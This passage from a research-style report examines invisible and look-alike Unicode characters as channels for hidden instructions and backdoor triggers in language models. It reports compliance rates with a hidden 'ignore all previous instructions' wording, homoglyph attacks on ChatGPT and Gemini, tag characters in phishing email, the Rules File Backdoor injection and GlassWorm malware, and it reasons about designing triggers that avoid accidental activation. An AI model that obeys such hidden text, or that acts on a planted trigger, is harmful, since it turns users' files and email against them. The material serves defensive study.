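Graves also tried a more aggressive hidden instruction to ignore all previous instructions. Compliance was lower than with the neutral wording for Opus (23.9% against 32.0%) and GPT-5.2 (6.1% against 11.8%), but higher for Sonnet (59.6% against 43.7%). The comparison is uneven because every prompt with the aggressive wording included full decoding rules, while the neutral group apparently includes the prompts without hints. The additional help may explain Sonnet's increase, and it probably made the other two models' decreases smaller.

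A model can follow hidden text without having been poisoned. GPT-4o-mini's low compliance with such text doesn't mean it would be safe from an invisible trigger, because a backdoored model doesn't have to decode the trigger to respond to it.

The results also don't cover chat applications, which may clean a message before sending it to the model. Graves cautions that the results may not apply to open-weight models.

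### Look-alike digits in ChatGPT and Gemini

Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, tested look-alike characters on chat assistants. They wanted to deter students from pasting homework questions into ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude by altering the questions so that a person can still read them but an assistant gets them wrong.

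The first attempts by Alexander and colleagues failed. ChatGPT and Gemini still answered a question about whether the product of a nonzero rational number and an irrational number is irrational, even when the researchers had replaced nearly every character and people found it difficult to read. When the researchers deleted the word "rational", the assistants put it back. The researchers suspect that the models have memorized well-known textbook questions and use them to fill the gaps.

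They then exploited this tendency. They changed the question to ask about the product of 7x and y, and replaced the 7 with a look-alike. ChatGPT left out the 7 and gave the textbook proof for xy. In a puzzle that normally involves an 8-gallon jug, they replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6, and Gemini still started with 8 gallons.

The researchers chose characters by asking an assistant what each one was and keeping those it could not identify. They give examples, not a systematic list. Gemini failed to recognize one look-alike of the digit 7 and one of 6. ChatGPT read a look-alike of 7 as π when it appeared four times in a sum, but as 1 when it appeared once. In the second case, it also said that some symbols had not displayed correctly. Because the reading can depend on context, a list of recognized characters would be of limited use even for a single model. The paper does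 not specify which versions of the assistants the researchers tested.

The main experiment used 69 questions without images. The researchers report that they could make both assistants fail on all of them, with these averages:

| Assistant | Mean attempts per question | Most attempts | Mean characters replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.54 | 5 | 3.09 |
| Gemini | 1.67 | 12 | 3.01 |

They tried Claude on only a few questions, because it requires an account and they worried that a saved history might affect the results.

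The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the look-alikes. Alexander and colleagues report no results for the reworded questions in ordinary digits, and the lowest number of replaced characters was zero, so rewording alone was apparently enough to cause an error at least once. They also repeated questions until the assistant failed, so they counted some errors that would have happened anyway.

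Still, the individual examples show that neither application converted these look-alikes to ordinary digits before the model answered. Even an assistant that reads an altered word correctly could have a backdoor triggered by the unusual tokens.

### Tag characters in phishing email

Spammers have long used invisible characters to get past filters. Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) describes several phishing campaigns that inserted these characters into keywords in the subject line or body of an email. A filter that searches for one of those keywords then fails to find it, although the recipient sees the word as usual.

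In September, Microsoft (2026) described a much larger campaign that used tag characters in this way. Its researchers found the campaign by accident, with a detection rule meant to find hidden instructions to AI assistants. The first version of the rule matched every tag character, so it kept catching the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. After they excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches were harmless messages from email-security systems, mailbox providers and researchers testing the characters.

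The number of matches then jumped:

| Date in 2026 | Messages matching the rule |
|---|---|
| February 8 | About 21,000 |
| February 9 | More than 1.3 million |
| February 11 | More than 2.3 million |
| February 26 | About 2.37 million, the peak |
| Late March | About 80% fewer per weekday than in the first phase |
| After May 15 | Few, with occasional small spikes |

The jump marks the start of the new technique. The campaign nearly stopped at weekends, and February 8 was a Sunday, but the counts had also been low on the preceding weekdays, so the start of a working week doesn't fully explain the jump. The broader campaign began earlier and continued after the senders had mostly stopped using tag characters.

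About 96% of the matches came from senders who used finance-themed domain names and advertised business loans and credit. Microsoft examined a sample of the messages and found no hidden instructions. The senders had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding".

The counts measure how many messages in Microsoft's email-security data matched the rule, not how many people opened them, how many AI assistants processed them, or how any model responded. Other checks, such as sender reputation, flagged more than 99% of the messages, so most assistants probably never summarized one.

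The campaign does show how quickly a rare character can become common. The number of matches rose by a factor of about 62 overnight:

1,300,000 / 21,000 ≈ 62

If a model reading all this email had a backdoor that responded to any tag character, its false activations from these messages would have risen by the same factor, however carefully the attacker had measured the character's frequency the month before. A trigger made of several tag characters in a fixed order would have avoided this, because the phishing messages used a single character as a separator.

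Such email can also affect training even if no one intends to poison a model. If a company fine-tunes a spam filter on messages from this period, nearly every example with a tag character inside a word will be labeled "phishing". The filter may learn to flag any message that contains one. This could look like a backdoor, although the labels are correct and the association is useful. Microsoft recommends treating these characters as a warning sign.

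### Public code and configuration files

People and software can also receive different text from program code. *Trojan Source* (Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, 2021) used the control characters that set writing direction, which can make a code editor display parts of a line in a different order from the one in the file. The attack, which requires no language model, can make a reviewer see a harmless comment where the computer receives an instruction.

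Attackers have since used invisible characters to hide entire malicious programs. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, gives GlassWorm as its example. GlassWorm, first reported in 2025, is malware that hides its code in private-use characters, which many editors display as blank space. A short visible program decodes the hidden part and runs it.

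Private-use characters also pass through all five cleaning operations compared in the previous section. They have no decomposition for NFKC to apply, they are not format characters, and Unicode doesn't classify them as default ignorable. A developer has to delete them explicitly, as Hugging Face's BERT tokenizer does.

Many software projects include a configuration file, often called a rules file, that tells a coding assistant which style or libraries to use. In March 2025 the security company Pillar Security described an attack on these files that it named the Rules File Backdoor. An attacker uses invisible characters to hide instructions in a rules file, and an assistant such as GitHub Copilot or Cursor may then add malicious code to the project. The attack is a prompt injection rather than a backdoor in the model, and deleting the hidden text ends it.

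A rules file would still be a convenient way to deliver a trigger to a backdoored model. The assistant loads the file automatically, so the trigger could be present in every session without the user typing or pasting anything. Developers also copy rules files between projects, and would copy the invisible characters with them.

Public code matters for poisoning because developers train models on it. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that attackers can manipulate parts of public web datasets in practice. Hu and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment that planted text can teach an agent to run an attacker's command. GlassWorm is evidence that invisible characters can go unnoticed in code that people distribute and install. If a crawler collects such a file before someone removes it, a copy may stay in the training data.

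The same files can make an attacker's job harder, since malware that contains the trigger by chance counts as a clean example and weakens the backdoor. A fixed sequence would be much less affected than a single character. Imagine a hidden program of 10,000 characters, drawn evenly and at random from a set of 16 invisible ones. Each character appears about 625 times, while the expected number of occurrences of a particular six-character sequence is roughly

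10,000 / 16⁶ ≈ 0.0006

Real hidden programs are less random than this, so some sequences would be more common. An attacker could still choose a sequence that doesn't appear in known malware.

MITRE's advice for detecting this technique is hard to apply to training data. MITRE recommends looking for scripts that contain many invisible characters and then decode hidden content, start other programs or connect to the internet. A corpus pipeline stores code without running it, so it can check only for the invisible characters. That check relies on a high concentration of them, but a trigger may need only a few.

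### What vendors strip or flag

Microsoft's September 2026 account gives the most detail about a vendor's response. Its email-security service, Defender for Office 365, flags messages that contain tag characters. Defender can also read the text from an image of the message, a defence Boucher and colleagues proposed for language models. A separate protection looks for emails containing instructions that an AI system can read but the user cannot see.

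Microsoft advises other companies to remove or normalize tag characters and other invisible characters before searching an email for keywords or letting an AI assistant read it.

Most of the phishing messages were sent through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform. In a statement published with Microsoft's findings, ActiveCampaign said it had tested the technique on its own moderation system. It reported that messages with invisible characters received the same verdicts as messages without them, and that the system treated heavy use of the characters as suspicious. The statement gives no test figures, and a system that reacts to heavy use may miss a single character.

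Graves shared preliminary results with Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing *Reverse CAPTCHA*, but the paper doesn't describe any changes by either company. Graves considers filtering at the tokenizer the most robust defence, because the model would never receive the hidden text. Like the Unicode Consortium, he warns against deleting every zero-width character.

If a company's email filter flags invisible characters but doesn't strip them, the message may go to a quarantine folder with its text unchanged. This protects the recipient, but if the company later trains a model on the folder's contents, the characters will still be in the training data.
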